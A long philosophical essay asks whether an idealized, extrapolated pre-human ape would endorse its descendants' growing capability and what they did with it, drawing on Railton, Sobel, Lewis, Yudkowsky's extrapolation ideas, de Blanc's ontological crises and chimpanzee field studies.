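A very distant verdict can still be definite, but the more distant it is, the less it can be called the ape's own. Yudkowsky thinks distance should weaken approval more than objection. He says people extrapolating a friend should stop much earlier, at the point beyond which the friend would no longer readily agree, because humans are unreliable at it and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. Nobody can meddle in the life of an extinct ape, but humans who extrapolate one have a different reason to distrust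 their results, since they are the descendants being judged.

### The adviser and the advised

Philosophers developed a version of this operation before Yudkowsky, to explain what is good for a person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with a person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

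Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the theory has this two-person form because simpler ones fail. If whatever I desire is good for me, then so is a harmful drug that I desire without knowing its long-term effects. Defining my good as whatever I would desire for myself if I were fully informed also fails. The informed version of an uneducated labourer may have discovered the joy of proving theorems, but his taste for hard mathematics tells us little about a good life for the labourer. Likewise, an extrapolated ape might find a day of eating figs unbearably dull, which is no reason to think that figs are bad for apes. So Railton asks A+ for advice and ignores what A+ wants for himself. The advice may still be surprising. For example, Moret allows that extrapolated animals might want the real animals "uplifted" (made more intelligent).

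Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he imagines being A. Improving a person may disturb what we are trying to measure, and Railton says we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for this. Nobody has such a theory, and although the disturbance is small in Lonnie's case, it would be huge for an ape that had acquired the mind of a historian.

Shemmer argues that A+ also needs a standard for turning his own wants into advice for A. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't show that doing so would be good for the neighbour. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer instead requires that A could in principle reasonably accept the advice, even if only because someone A has reason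 to trust could follow the justification. Trusting its mother wouldn't help an ape meet this condition, because she couldn't follow the justification either.

Railton offers some reasons to expect definite answers. We can usually say how a small change in someone's beliefs would change what they want, and a large change might be a series of small ones (if their order makes no difference, which he calls a big "if"). He also notes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs might more or less fix his desires. This second observation helps little with an ape, because it is about humans, who already share most of their psychology. A creature with a different psychology, such as one of Darwin's bees, could share all our factual beliefs and still think it a duty to kill her brothers.

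The question about the ape also differs from Railton's. He asks what is good for A, and human history happened several million years after the pre-human ape lived, so it couldn't be good or bad for the ape in any ordinary sense. The extrapolated ape's advice could also differ from its opinion. It might admire its descendants and still want the real ape not to think about them, because worrying about them would make the real ape less happy. Endorsement is about the extrapolated ape's own opinion. But tastes it acquired along with its new mind can influence that opinion, so that it approves of libraries because it now likes reading. A procedure can partly guard against this by having the extrapolated ape judge history only by what it cared about before, though "endorse" would then mean something narrower.

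### Why improve a creature's desires at all?

If things are good for people because people desire them, it seems odd to consult desires that nobody has. The philosopher David Enoch pressed this objection in "Why Idealize?", and Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied to him. Enoch compares desires to a watch. You change the batteries because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, then any reading would be correct and you would have no reason to improve the watch. So people who improve desires before consulting them seem to be treating desires as instruments for detecting a value that is there anyway. If they deny this, Enoch suspects that they idealize only because actual desires give the wrong answers. (Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the two of them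 are incompatible.)

Idealizing fits how people ordinarily think. *On the limits of idealized values* observes that people often ask themselves what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by some emotion. Enoch answers that this habit makes most sense if they believe, perhaps falsely, that values exist independently of them and that clear thinking helps to detect those values. He concedes that his objection doesn't apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary understanding of value, and Sobel says that many prominent defenders of idealized desires have proposed this.

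Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. The woman wants the marriage as she imagines it. Information makes a desire responsive to what its object is like, and a theory that grounds value in desire has good reason to prefer such desires. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, keep the taster equally hungry and vary the order without any idea of which flavour ought to win. Sobel also points out that anyone who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to work out.

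This seems to me a good defence of "knew more" and a poor one of the other clauses, because it supports giving the ape an accurate view of what it is judging but not making the ape kinder or finding it better company. It suggests a rule for choosing p, which is to add only what the ape needs to see its descendants' history accurately. But the ape would need a very different mind to do that, whereas the ice cream taster keeps the same tongue throughout. Sobel himself has doubted that even humans could have a perfect forecast of every option, because someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what another kiss would be like as their very first. Similarly, an ape that had learned enough to assess city life might no longer be able to tell what a city would be like for an ape that hadn't.

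In one respect, Enoch's challenge is easier to meet for the ape than for a person. He treats actual desires as the natural default, but the ape has no actual attitude to human history, so the default gives "no verdict" on every item. Extrapolation has to give the ape an attitude where it had none, whereas Lonnie wanted to feel better all along and had only picked the wrong drink. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued more generally that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles in such theories can be. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also sees trouble in moving from means to ends. Zhuang argues that Railton's account either cannot easily explain why things that are good for someone in themselves should have any authority over that person, or becomes circular.

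### What "my group is safe" refers to

Sobel wants desires to be for their objects as they really are, but we would first have to determine what an ape's desire is about. Suppose an ape wants its group to be safe. The group is a few dozen animals that it knows by face, voice and smell, and they all died millions of years ago. If the desire is about those individuals, nothing in human history can satisfy or frustrate it. If it is about their descendants, it covers everyone alive. If it is about creatures that live together and know one another, the nearest modern equivalent may be a household. If it is about whoever helps in a fight, the nearest equivalent may be an army.

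"Safe" is just as hard to interpret. A commuter on a packed train is in very little danger, but a chimpanzee surrounded by that many unknown adults of its own species might well be in serious danger. So the same v can lead to "endorse" if safety means a low chance of violent death and to "reject" if it means having no strangers nearby.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model and it then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

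De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model back into the old one. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁, and let U be the goal, which scores each state in O₀. He looks for a map φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀, then scores each new state s by U(φ(s)). The map can be uncertain and spread one new state over several old ones. To choose φ, he pairs it with a map in the other direction and picks the pair that brings each model closest to reproducing the other's predictions about what follows each action and what the agent would see.

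He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends to the ends, the second place to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

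If the agent had instead wanted to stand second from the left, the same map would give a score of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one. The translation would therefore create a half-strength wish to stand in the middle, which the agent never had before.

The ape's "group" would probably be mapped like the middle place. In the forest, the same few dozen animals groomed it, warned it of leopards and fought beside it. In a city, friends, smoke alarms and the police do roughly these jobs, so a map based on what each thing does would count each of them as partly "my group". De Blanc's method couldn't produce this map. He describes the method as ad hoc and unworkable for large ontologies, and it assumes that the agent's senses stay the same, whereas an extrapolated ape gains language.

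Defining the ape's wants through its sensations, so that "my group is safe" just means feeling calm among familiar smells, would avoid translation, but a sedative and the right perfume would then satisfy the want completely. De Blanc rejects this approach for artificial agents because their designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. That reason doesn't apply to the ape, which evolved by natural selection and had no designer who cared about the world. The approach still seems wrong for apes, because a mother whose infant is missing goes looking for it and doesn't just try to stop feeling anxious.

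De Blanc notes that humans go through such changes too, and suggests finding out how they manage. They often manage easily. People who learn that a chair is mostly empty space still want to sit down. An ape's wants about food and pain would probably survive in the same way, since it would still recognise the food in a supermarket. But somebody has to choose how to translate its wants about other apes. One can leave that choice to the extrapolated ape, because it was the one who wanted its group to be safe, but its decision about what it meant by "my group" will depend on p.

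## Why an extrapolated ape would probably endorse more capable descendants

What an ape's wish for a safe "group" covers may depend on the procedure, but its verdict on capability growth depends on the procedure much less. The case for a favourable verdict has three premises:

1. The ape cares how its offspring fare.
2. Greater capability would help them get most of what it wants for them.
3. Once the ape understands the question, it can see this.

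If all three are true, the extrapolated ape has a reason to want more capable descendants. Almost any ape would have this reason, though something else the ape cares about could outweigh it. The commenter who gave the careful answer presumably had this in mind.

### How much the premises assume

The first premise is most likely to hold for mothers. Among chimpanzees, only mothers provide direct parental care, according to *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees*. Their young need them for food until weaning, at three to five years old, and many keep travelling with them until about age ten. Samuni, Tkaczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Maternal effects on offspring growth indicate post-weaning juvenile dependence in chimpanzees*, found that mothers still influence their offspring's growth after weaning. The premise is less certain for males, because a male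 who mates with many females and looks after no infants may have no particular interest in how his own offspring turn out. He might want capable young males around as strong allies, but he might also worry about them.

Even a devoted mother may not care about descendants in general. White, Lukas and colleagues (2025), in *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees*, point out that old female chimpanzees generally live apart from their daughters and probably can't tell which infants are their sons'. So a mother may have no special attachment to her grandchildren, let alone to people born six million years later. An extrapolation could extend her concern by having her notice that her daughter will one day care about an infant just as she does now, but the concern might fade with each generation. If each generation mattered half as much to her as the one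 before, someone twenty generations after her child would matter less than a millionth as much as the child, and humans are several hundred thousand generations away. The number of descendants wouldn't make up for this, because eight billion people offset only about 33 halvings.

An ape like that would still want its own child to be a bit more capable, and the child would want the same for its child. Each ape would approve of the next step in capability, but no single ape would approve of the whole progression. For one ape to endorse all of it, extrapolation has to produce a concern for descendants that hardly fades over generations. This is probably the largest assumption in the argument.

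The obvious evidence for the second premise is what intelligence has done for humans. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, though he adds that the civilization built on those brains came "for better and worse". Animals that can store food, understand infection and plan a defence will lose fewer infants. There is a similar argument for the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents who can choose among possible children, for instance by testing embryos, should choose the one likely to have the best life. The argument, as University of Oxford's *Procreative Beneficence* explains, is that traits such as memory and empathy are "all-purpose means", which help with whatever plans the child comes to have. The ape can likewise want capable descendants without knowing what they will want to do.

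Carter and Gordon argue that Savulescu hasn't shown that intelligence promotes well-being. *Procreative beneficence, intelligence, and the optimisation problem* replies that it probably does. Their dispute is about modest differences between people, so it has little bearing on the difference between an ape and a human. But some of what an ape wants for its offspring depends on how they compare with others. A mother who wants her son to outrank the other males gains nothing if they all become cleverer at the same rate. The lasting gains are against threats that don't get cleverer, such as drought, infection and, for the most part, leopards. So "most of what it wants for them" has to mean food, health and safety, and probably not rank.

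The third premise requires much weaker assumptions about the ape than a verdict on human history would. The ape only has to acquire the idea of a remote descendant and see that cleverer animals are better at getting what they want. It doesn't need to become kinder or wish it were a better ape, because intelligence would be as useful to its descendants whether the ape wants them to crush their neighbours or live in peace. The difficulty of translating "my group is safe" also matters less here, because more capable descendants are better able to achieve safety in any sense. Because the assumptions are so weak, the argument works under many procedures.

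The argument fails for wants that greater capability would frustrate. An ape might want its descendants to live exactly as it did, or to depend on their mothers for as long as its own young did. Ancestral apes may have had such wants, but nobody knows how strong they were.

### When the descendants want something else

The argument so far depends on the descendants using their capability for things the ape would want. In *A short story about differing intelligence levels*, the brilliant chimpanzees argue about whether humans would do this before they use the aliens' machine to create them. George and Robert both expect humans to be very capable. George expects them to want what chimpanzees want, and so to grow more food than they can eat and share the rest. Robert replies that a cleverer species may have wants that chimpanzees can't imagine.

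We can put their disagreement into a formula. Let s be the chance that the descendants use their power in line with the ancestor's values, G the gain to those values if they do, and L the loss if they don't, with both measured against descendants who never became more capable. The expected value of capability growth, by the ancestor's standards, is

sG − (1 − s)L

Suppose G = 10 and L = 15. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure either quantity for an ape.

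| s | sG | (1 − s)L | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

The break-even point is s = L/(G + L), so it depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the loss were nine times the gain, s would have to exceed 0.9.

The chimpanzees in the story try to improve all of these quantities. They want humans for the harvests (G). They give the humans weak limbs and flat feet to keep them out of the forest, which is meant to reduce L, and a fondness for furry animals with big eyes, which is meant to raise s. The chimpanzees go ahead, and it turns out badly for them. But the story's humans are manufactured and have only the sympathies the chimpanzees thought to specify. Real pre-human apes passed on their appetites and attachments without having to list them, so s is probably higher for real descendants than for manufactured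 ones.

The probability that the ape would endorse what its descendants did may still not be very high. If Sotala is right that people mostly act on the old motives, that doesn't mean they act in line with the ape's values. A man who loves his children may ruin another family to provide for them, and if the ape cares about all its descendants, it cares about both families.

The verdict on capability growth is therefore less independent of the verdict on outcomes than it first seemed, because any reason to expect bad outcomes lowers s or raises L, and so is also a reason against capability growth. The two verdicts can still differ, since an ape could reasonably favour capability growth at s = 0.7 and then be appalled by what followed.

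The commenter is fairly confident about capability but doubts that the question about outcomes has an answer. That doubt could also undermine the confidence. If there is no fact about which uses of power the ape would approve of, there is no single value of s either. The favourable verdict still holds if s is above the break-even point under every acceptable procedure. With G and L as above, it would hold if the procedures gave values of s between 0.65 and 0.9. If they gave values between 0.5 and 0.7, whether the ape endorses capability growth would have no definite answer, for the same reason that the question about outcomes has none.

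### In itself, as a means, or as a gamble

An ape might endorse capability for its own sake, as a father can be proud that his daughter plays chess brilliantly without thinking chess is useful. In that case s doesn't matter. But nothing in the experiments on chimpanzees suggests that they value cleverness in this way, and an extrapolated ape might value it only because it had just become clever itself.

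The three premises support the conclusion that the ape would endorse greater capability as a means to an end. The ape approves of its descendants' capability because it expects them to use it to stay fed and safe. If they use it for something the ape hates, the ape has to conclude that its approval was a mistake.

An ape could endorse capability as a gamble as long as the odds were good enough. At s = 0.7 there is a 30% chance of loss. An ape that accepted those odds could hate the result and still think it had been right to accept. It could also refuse them if it disliked risk for its own sake, which the formula assumes it doesn't. Jones and Call's chimpanzees responded to uncertainty about food, but that doesn't tell us how much risk they would take with their descendants.

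The timing of the ape's verdict matters. Before the event, the ape has to guess at s, so its endorsement is partly a gamble. If the procedure first teaches it the whole of human history, it no longer has to guess. It can still admire the capability, or judge that the bet was a good one at the time, but whether the capability served its values is now only a question about outcomes.

### What the ancestors paid

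The formula also leaves out how capability growth harmed the apes and early humans in between. They never saw the results, and some of them died giving birth to infants with larger heads.

Anatomists have long described human birth as uniquely difficult. The usual explanation is that walking upright favoured a compact pelvis while brains were getting larger. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, find that this apparent uniqueness is partly an artefact of applying human measurements to other animals. When they measured the narrowest part of the entrance to the birth canal in each species, humans still had the tightest fit of any living ape, but squirrel monkeys and bushbabies had tighter ones. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn. Chimpanzees give birth much more easily. White and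 colleagues note that reviews of how chimpanzees die, in the wild and in captivity, mention no deaths from complications of childbirth. For an ape whose daughters gave birth as easily as chimpanzees do, human childbirth would therefore be a real loss, even if some monkeys have it worse.

The ape may not have been able to get the intelligence without difficult births and helpless newborns. In a University of Zurich news release, Martin Haeusler calls these, with the long period of learning that follows, a prerequisite for the evolution of human intelligence. Difficult birth doesn't produce intelligence by itself, as the squirrel monkeys show.

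Natural selection also has a downside, since it works through animals that die early or have no young. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that replacing one gene variant with another often takes about 30 times as many deaths as there are animals in a generation. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* points out that this toll is a problem only under hard selection, where animals die because they fall short of a fixed standard. When animals compete for a limited number of places, roughly as many fail whatever their genes are, and selection only affects which ones, so an ape shouldn't blame capability growth for those deaths.

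We can include the remaining cost by subtracting a term C, which the ancestors pay whether or not the gamble comes off:

sG − (1 − s)L − C

With the illustrative numbers and s = 0.7, the ape should still accept as long as C is below 2.5. If C is 2, the break-even value of s rises from 0.6 to 0.68. So a moderate C doesn't defeat the argument, but it leaves little margin. C also weakens the argument more if the ape cares mainly about its near descendants, who bear C long before anyone receives G.

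### Harm to relatives outside the line

More capable descendants can also hurt the ape's other relatives, and living apes offer some evidence about how much this would have troubled it. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ngogo chimpanzees in Uganda killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, then expanded their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%. In the three years before the expansion, Ngogo females had 15 infants, and an infant had a 41% chance of dying before the age of three. In the three years after, they had 37 infants, and the chance of dying was 8%. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect 7.4 of her offspring to reach the age of three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

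This was one expansion by one unusually large group, so other factors could have contributed. Wood and colleagues checked the obvious one, a better fruit supply, and found no increase in the proportion of trees bearing fruit. They think the extra territory fed the mothers better, and that having fewer neighbours may have protected infants, because chimpanzees often kill infants from other groups.

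A mother's infants at Ngogo benefited greatly from her group's power, which did terrible harm to infants in other groups. If pre-human apes felt about outsiders roughly as these chimpanzees act, harm to side branches would hardly reduce their approval of capability growth. But the fact that chimpanzees kill outsiders and benefit from it doesn't establish that they would approve on reflection. Males did nearly all of the killing, so we know even less about what the mothers would have been willing to do. If the ancestors treated outsiders more as bonobos do than as chimpanzees do, they might have given their relatives' losses much more weight.

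The Ngogo case also complicates the idea that pre-human apes would collectively have endorsed capability growth. Every group has reason to want its own descendants to become more capable and its neighbours' descendants not to, so their wishes conflict. Most of this rivalry disappears over millions of years because family lines mix, and an ape of six million years ago who has any human descendants today is almost certainly an ancestor of every living person. But many apes of that time have no human descendants today, and the instrumental argument gives them no reason to approve of capability growth.

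### Hands before brains

*The Evolution of Humans Was Net-Negative for Human Values* (Davis, 2024) implies that an ape should also care about the order in which its descendants acquire their abilities. It starts by mocking the search for the moment when efforts to make AI safe went wrong, and traces the mistake back through the ancient Greeks to the evolution of the thumb. Davis published it on April 1 under a note that "publication date is significant", so it is at least partly a joke, but its reasoning still deserves an answer.

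Davis builds on Bostrom's idea that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If a less intelligent species could have started one, it would have done so earlier. Davis adds that technology takes more than intelligence. Humans inherited hands that had evolved for climbing trees and happened to be good for making tools. Crows have no hands, and octopuses live underwater, where they can't light a fire. A species with such disadvantages might need to be much more intelligent than humans to develop technology, and so would be wiser by the time it could build dangerous machines. Davis thinks that most of the value of any civilization lies in the superintelligent machines it eventually creates, and that the values of different biological species probably overlap more with one another than with those of a badly made AI. If so,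 humans should prefer that a more intelligent but less dexterous species had taken their place.

The claim about hands has some support. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* finds that the length of the human thumb relative to the fingers has changed little since the last common ancestor with chimpanzees, so the hand was largely in place before the brain expanded. But Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, compared 95 living and extinct primate species and found that those with relatively longer thumbs tend to have larger brains. Nearly all the human relatives in the study had unusually long thumbs for a primate, but only one, *Australopithecus sediba*, still stood out after they accounted for brain size. They don't treat brain size as a measure of general intelligence, and their data don't cover crows. Still, among primates at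 least, clumsier hands tend to go with smaller brains, which makes a cleverer but clumsier ape less likely.

The weaker step is the inference that more intelligence leads to better management. A cleverer species would also invent dangerous things faster once it started, so it would manage them better only if its ability to control them grew more than its ability to build them. Davis makes the conclusion conditional on something like this but doesn't argue that the condition holds.

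The choice also depends on how likely a replacement is to evolve. *Not all x-risk is the same* suggests that other apes might evolve human-like capabilities after a while, or quite different organisms might after a long while, but that this might never happen. Suppose, again just for illustration, that humans have s = 0.7 and the cleverer species would have s = 0.9, with G and L as before. Humans are then worth +2.5 and the other species +7.5, so giving up humans for a chance of the other species is worthwhile only if that chance is better than one in three.

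That calculation uses human values, as Davis does, and counts the other species' success as much as our own. A pre-human ape that cares about its own line would get little or nothing from a civilization of crows. But it might prefer a different version of its own descendants, who became much more intelligent before they could make much. Capability growth combines intelligence with the power to act, and under the instrumental argument both are good for the same reason. If power comes first, s may be low just when L becomes large. An ape that understood this would have reason to want its descendants to become intelligent before they had dexterous hands, but the evidence on thumbs suggests that the hands came first.

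## Why endorsing the capability does not settle what was done with it

Even if the ape accepts the whole bargain, including the brains, the hands that came before them, the difficult births and the odds, it doesn't follow that it also accepts the human history that resulted. There are three separate reasons for this.

One reason is that approving of a gamble is different from approving of its result. A woman with a bad knee agrees to an operation that works for nineteen patients out of twenty, and it leaves her lame. She can think she was right to agree and still hate the outcome. An ape that finds the expected value of capability growth positive is like the woman before her operation, because it has approved of the gamble but hasn't yet judged its result. A bad gamble can also turn out well, as when a man drives home drunk and arrives safely. An ape might love how its descendants turned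 out and still think the risk was too great, perhaps because a few of them came close to nuclear war in 1962.

Someone can also approve of a power without approving of how it is used. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, discusses Cynthia, an imaginary woman whom the philosopher Allen Buchanan and his co-authors invented. Cynthia has enough empathy to be an excellent social worker, but she uses it to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees. Someone who knew exactly what she would do could still think empathy is a good thing to have. According to Vaccari, Bostrom's answer to such cases is that a trait is good if it would normally add to the value of a life across a wide range of plausible situations. That seems right about empathy, and probably about intelligence, but it doesn't justify what Cynthia does to the retirees.

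Finally, someone may approve of a thing under one description but not under another. A father is delighted that his daughter is marrying the man she loves, but doesn't know that the same man swindled him out of his savings. Telling him will change his attitude. He will still have to decide how much each description matters to him, and no further fact about the wedding will decide it for him. Similarly, "my descendants live on every continent" and "strangers cut down the forest" may describe the same events. The argument for capability growth relied on a description that included little more than the descendants becoming better at getting what they wanted.

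### What the descendants did

How far the ape's values reach depends on the outcome. We can compare a few outcomes with three things the ape might have cared about: its kin, its own group, and apes generally, including humans. We count all its descendants as kin, assuming its concern hardly fades over the generations.

The strongest points in the descendants' favour are the size of the human population and the share of children who survive. The United Nations (2024) estimated the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projected a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, report that more than two in five newborns died before age five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, and one in 27 in 2024.

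A mother who wanted her young to live would presumably be very pleased with the 2024 figure, but would have had little reason to be pleased with the one for 1800. Before the Ngogo chimpanzees expanded their territory, their infants had a 41% chance of dying by the age of three, which is about as bad as the human figure for 1800. So for nearly all of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, human children may have survived little more often than those chimpanzees. After the expansion, the chimpanzees' figure fell to 8%, lower than that of the world's children in 1950. These figures cover slightly different ages, and Ngogo is an unusual group. Still, the comparison suggests that human intelligence didn't automatically keep most children alive, and that people have only recently used it to do so.

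Her verdict on the present also depends on whether she considers each child's chance of survival or the total number of deaths. The chance of survival has improved enormously, but she would have far more deaths to grieve than any ape ever did. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the United Nations estimation group UN IGME, reports that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, more than ten times the number of chimpanzees alive in the wild. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) adds that proven, low-cost measures could prevent most of these deaths, so the descendants are partly responsible for them.

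An ape that cared about its own group would get less from population growth if it wanted familiar company. According to the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), 45% of the world's population now lives in cities, more than double the share in 1950.

The disappearance of the other hominins is harder to judge. A hundred thousand years ago, our species shared the planet with several others, including the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia, the Denisovans farther east, and a very small hominin on the Indonesian island of Flores. Only ours is left, and researchers disagree about why. Humans may have killed some Neanderthals, taken their game or given them diseases. But there were never many Neanderthals, and they lived through abrupt climate changes, so they might have died out anyway. Humans also interbred with them, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa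 get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

An ape that lived six million years ago would count Neanderthals as its descendants just as much as us. If modern humans killed them off, some of the ape's descendants destroyed others. If the climate killed them, the ape could regret losing them without blaming the survivors. An ape given full knowledge would know which of these happened, but the humans running the thought experiment don't, so they can't work out the ape's verdict.

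The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes every other species of great ape (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) as endangered or critically endangered. People have cleared their forests, hunted them and infected them with human diseases. Laboratories used captive chimpanzees in medical experiments for much of the twentieth century, and zoos still keep them. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages, along with sending children to school, among the ordinary practices that people may one day recognise as crimes.

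An ape that cared about apes generally would object to most of this. If it cared only about kin, its objection would depend on whether it lived before those lines split from ours. If it felt about neighbouring groups as the Ngogo chimpanzees seem to, it might not object at all. Captivity is harder to judge than decline, because a good zoo provides food, medical care and safety from leopards, which is most of what a mother was assumed to want for her offspring. An ape that objected to good zoos would have to want more for the apes kept there, such as a forest to move around in or companions of their own choosing.

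People also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. None of the three concerns gives the ape a reason to object, and wild chimpanzees hunt and eat monkeys. If anything, an ape that wants its descendants fed has a mild reason to approve. It might come to care about chickens by reflecting on how much it dislikes pain, but that would depend on the kind of reflection someone had added.

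That leaves art, science and religion, for which apes have no concepts. The ape could approve of some of their effects, since antibiotics save infants, and people who sing or pray together often look after one another, though they sometimes attack people who pray differently. But the ape would then be approving only of saving infants and of mutual help. We can't infer from what we know about apes' wants whether it is good that somebody composed the *Iliad* or worked out the age of the universe.

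| Outcome | Concern for kin | Concern for own group | Concern for apes generally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human numbers and child survival | Favourable | Favourable if descendants count as the group | Favourable |
| Loss of other hominins | Regret; blame depends on the cause | None, unless they count as the group | Regret; blame depends on the cause |
| Decline and captivity of great apes | Unfavourable if the ape lived before the lines split | Little or no objection | Unfavourable |
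| Slaughter of other animals | Favourable as a source of food; none on the animals | The same | The same |
| Art, science and religion | None, apart from useful effects | None, apart from useful effects | None, apart from useful effects |

We can therefore plausibly say how the ape would judge child survival, and how it would judge the treatment of great apes if we specify which ape is judging and what it cares about. We cannot say how it would judge the treatment of chickens for their own sake, or art for its own sake. We also cannot combine these judgments into an overall verdict, because the ape's starting values do not determine how many surviving children would make up for one caged chimpanzee.

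### Goods an ape cannot yet grasp

The gaps in the bottom rows might reflect how little an ape understands, and it may value things it doesn't know about. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are a kind of idealised imaginative acquaintance with it. Dispositions can exist before anything triggers them. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and someone who would love mangoes already has that disposition before tasting one.

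Bostrom applies this to posthumans, possible future people with abilities far beyond ours. According to Vaccari, he thinks some goods may already be among our values because of our current dispositions, even though only posthumans would have the mental powers and senses to appreciate them. Nicholas Agar, who criticises the argument, illustrates it with a man who likes music but can't fully understand Bach's Mass in B Minor. If the man would enjoy the Mass once he was acquainted with it, it may already be among his musical values.

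The ape may be like this listener. Chimpanzees drum on the roots of trees and call in chorus, so a pre-human ape that enjoyed such things may already have been disposed to value choirs. If the extrapolated ape endorsed choirs, it would be finding out what it had valued all along, and the procedure would only have introduced it to choirs. Many of the blanks in the table could be filled in this way. Real apes may have no desires about their desires, but Lewis's definition requires only that they would have them under ideal conditions.

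The argument has an advantage here that it lacks when Bostrom uses it. Agar compares Bostrom's enthusiasm to being willing to buy a house without seeing it. But the ape is judging a kind of life that people have already lived, so they know from experience what it includes, such as the sound of a choir.

However, a disposition is always a disposition to respond in some way under certain conditions, and a creature has different dispositions for different conditions. Flour is disposed to become bread if you add water and yeast and bake it, and to become glue if you just add water. Nobody can say what flour is disposed to become without saying what else goes in. Before an ape could be acquainted with a Mass, someone would have to give it language, a longer memory and a good deal more, and different ways of doing this might produce different responses. (It is a further question whether approval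 should count if the additions themselves caused it.)

Lewis lists five questions that his definition leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Nolan notes that who "we" are may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the extreme case someone who talks about value speaks only for himself. A person who says that choirs were among the apes' values therefore has to specify which apes and which conditions.

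Agar thinks that Bostrom's version of the theory counts too many things as our values. People with a much better sense of smell might come to enjoy the scent of dog excrement, but that is no reason to count it among our values now. Some set of additions would presumably also lead an ape to enjoy public executions, as crowds of its descendants did. If choirs were among the ape's values all along because some additions would lead it to love them, then so were executions. Bostrom could reply that conditions which produce a love of executions aren't ideal. That may be true, but he would have to explain what makes conditions ideal without relying on whether they lead to the answers he likes.

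It is unclear what being acquainted with several lives involves. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises an argument by Sobel about an adviser who has to compare whole lives. If the adviser lives them one after another, it can't experience the later lives afresh, just as a person can't have a first kiss again, because it brings to them what it learned in the earlier ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgments at different times may conflict, and someone has to decide how to combine them. This is a serious problem for judging religion, since an ape might endorse monasteries after living as a devout monk but despise them after living as a Viking.

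One commenter on the summary objected that we can obviously compare some lives, since a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings from angry baboons. This is true, and it explains why child survival is one of the easier items. Another commenter suggested that if informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, we should say that neither life is better. If we applied this rule to the ape, many of the blanks in the table would stay blank.

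Even if somebody settled the conditions, Lewis's theory would yield a list of things the ape values but might not yield a verdict on history as a whole. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values are "diverse and incommensurable" and conflict in ways even God couldn't avoid, and adds that Lewis declined to say how to balance them. Lewis also thought that an ethics of equal concern for everybody betrays our particular affections, so he would have had no reason to expect better information alone to stop an ape from favouring its kin over other apes.

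### Why an objection may count for more

Yudkowsky suggests that extrapolated objections deserve more trust than extrapolated approvals. Under his rule for CEV, an extrapolated wish should lose force as it becomes harder to explain to the creature as it is now, and "do this" should lose force much faster than "don't do that". In his example, there is an 80% chance that we would eventually treasure cheesecake, after far more growth than we can picture, for reasons we couldn't understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this would justify urging anyone to devote their life to cheesecake now, but he thinks it would probably justify protecting the cheesecakes that exist.

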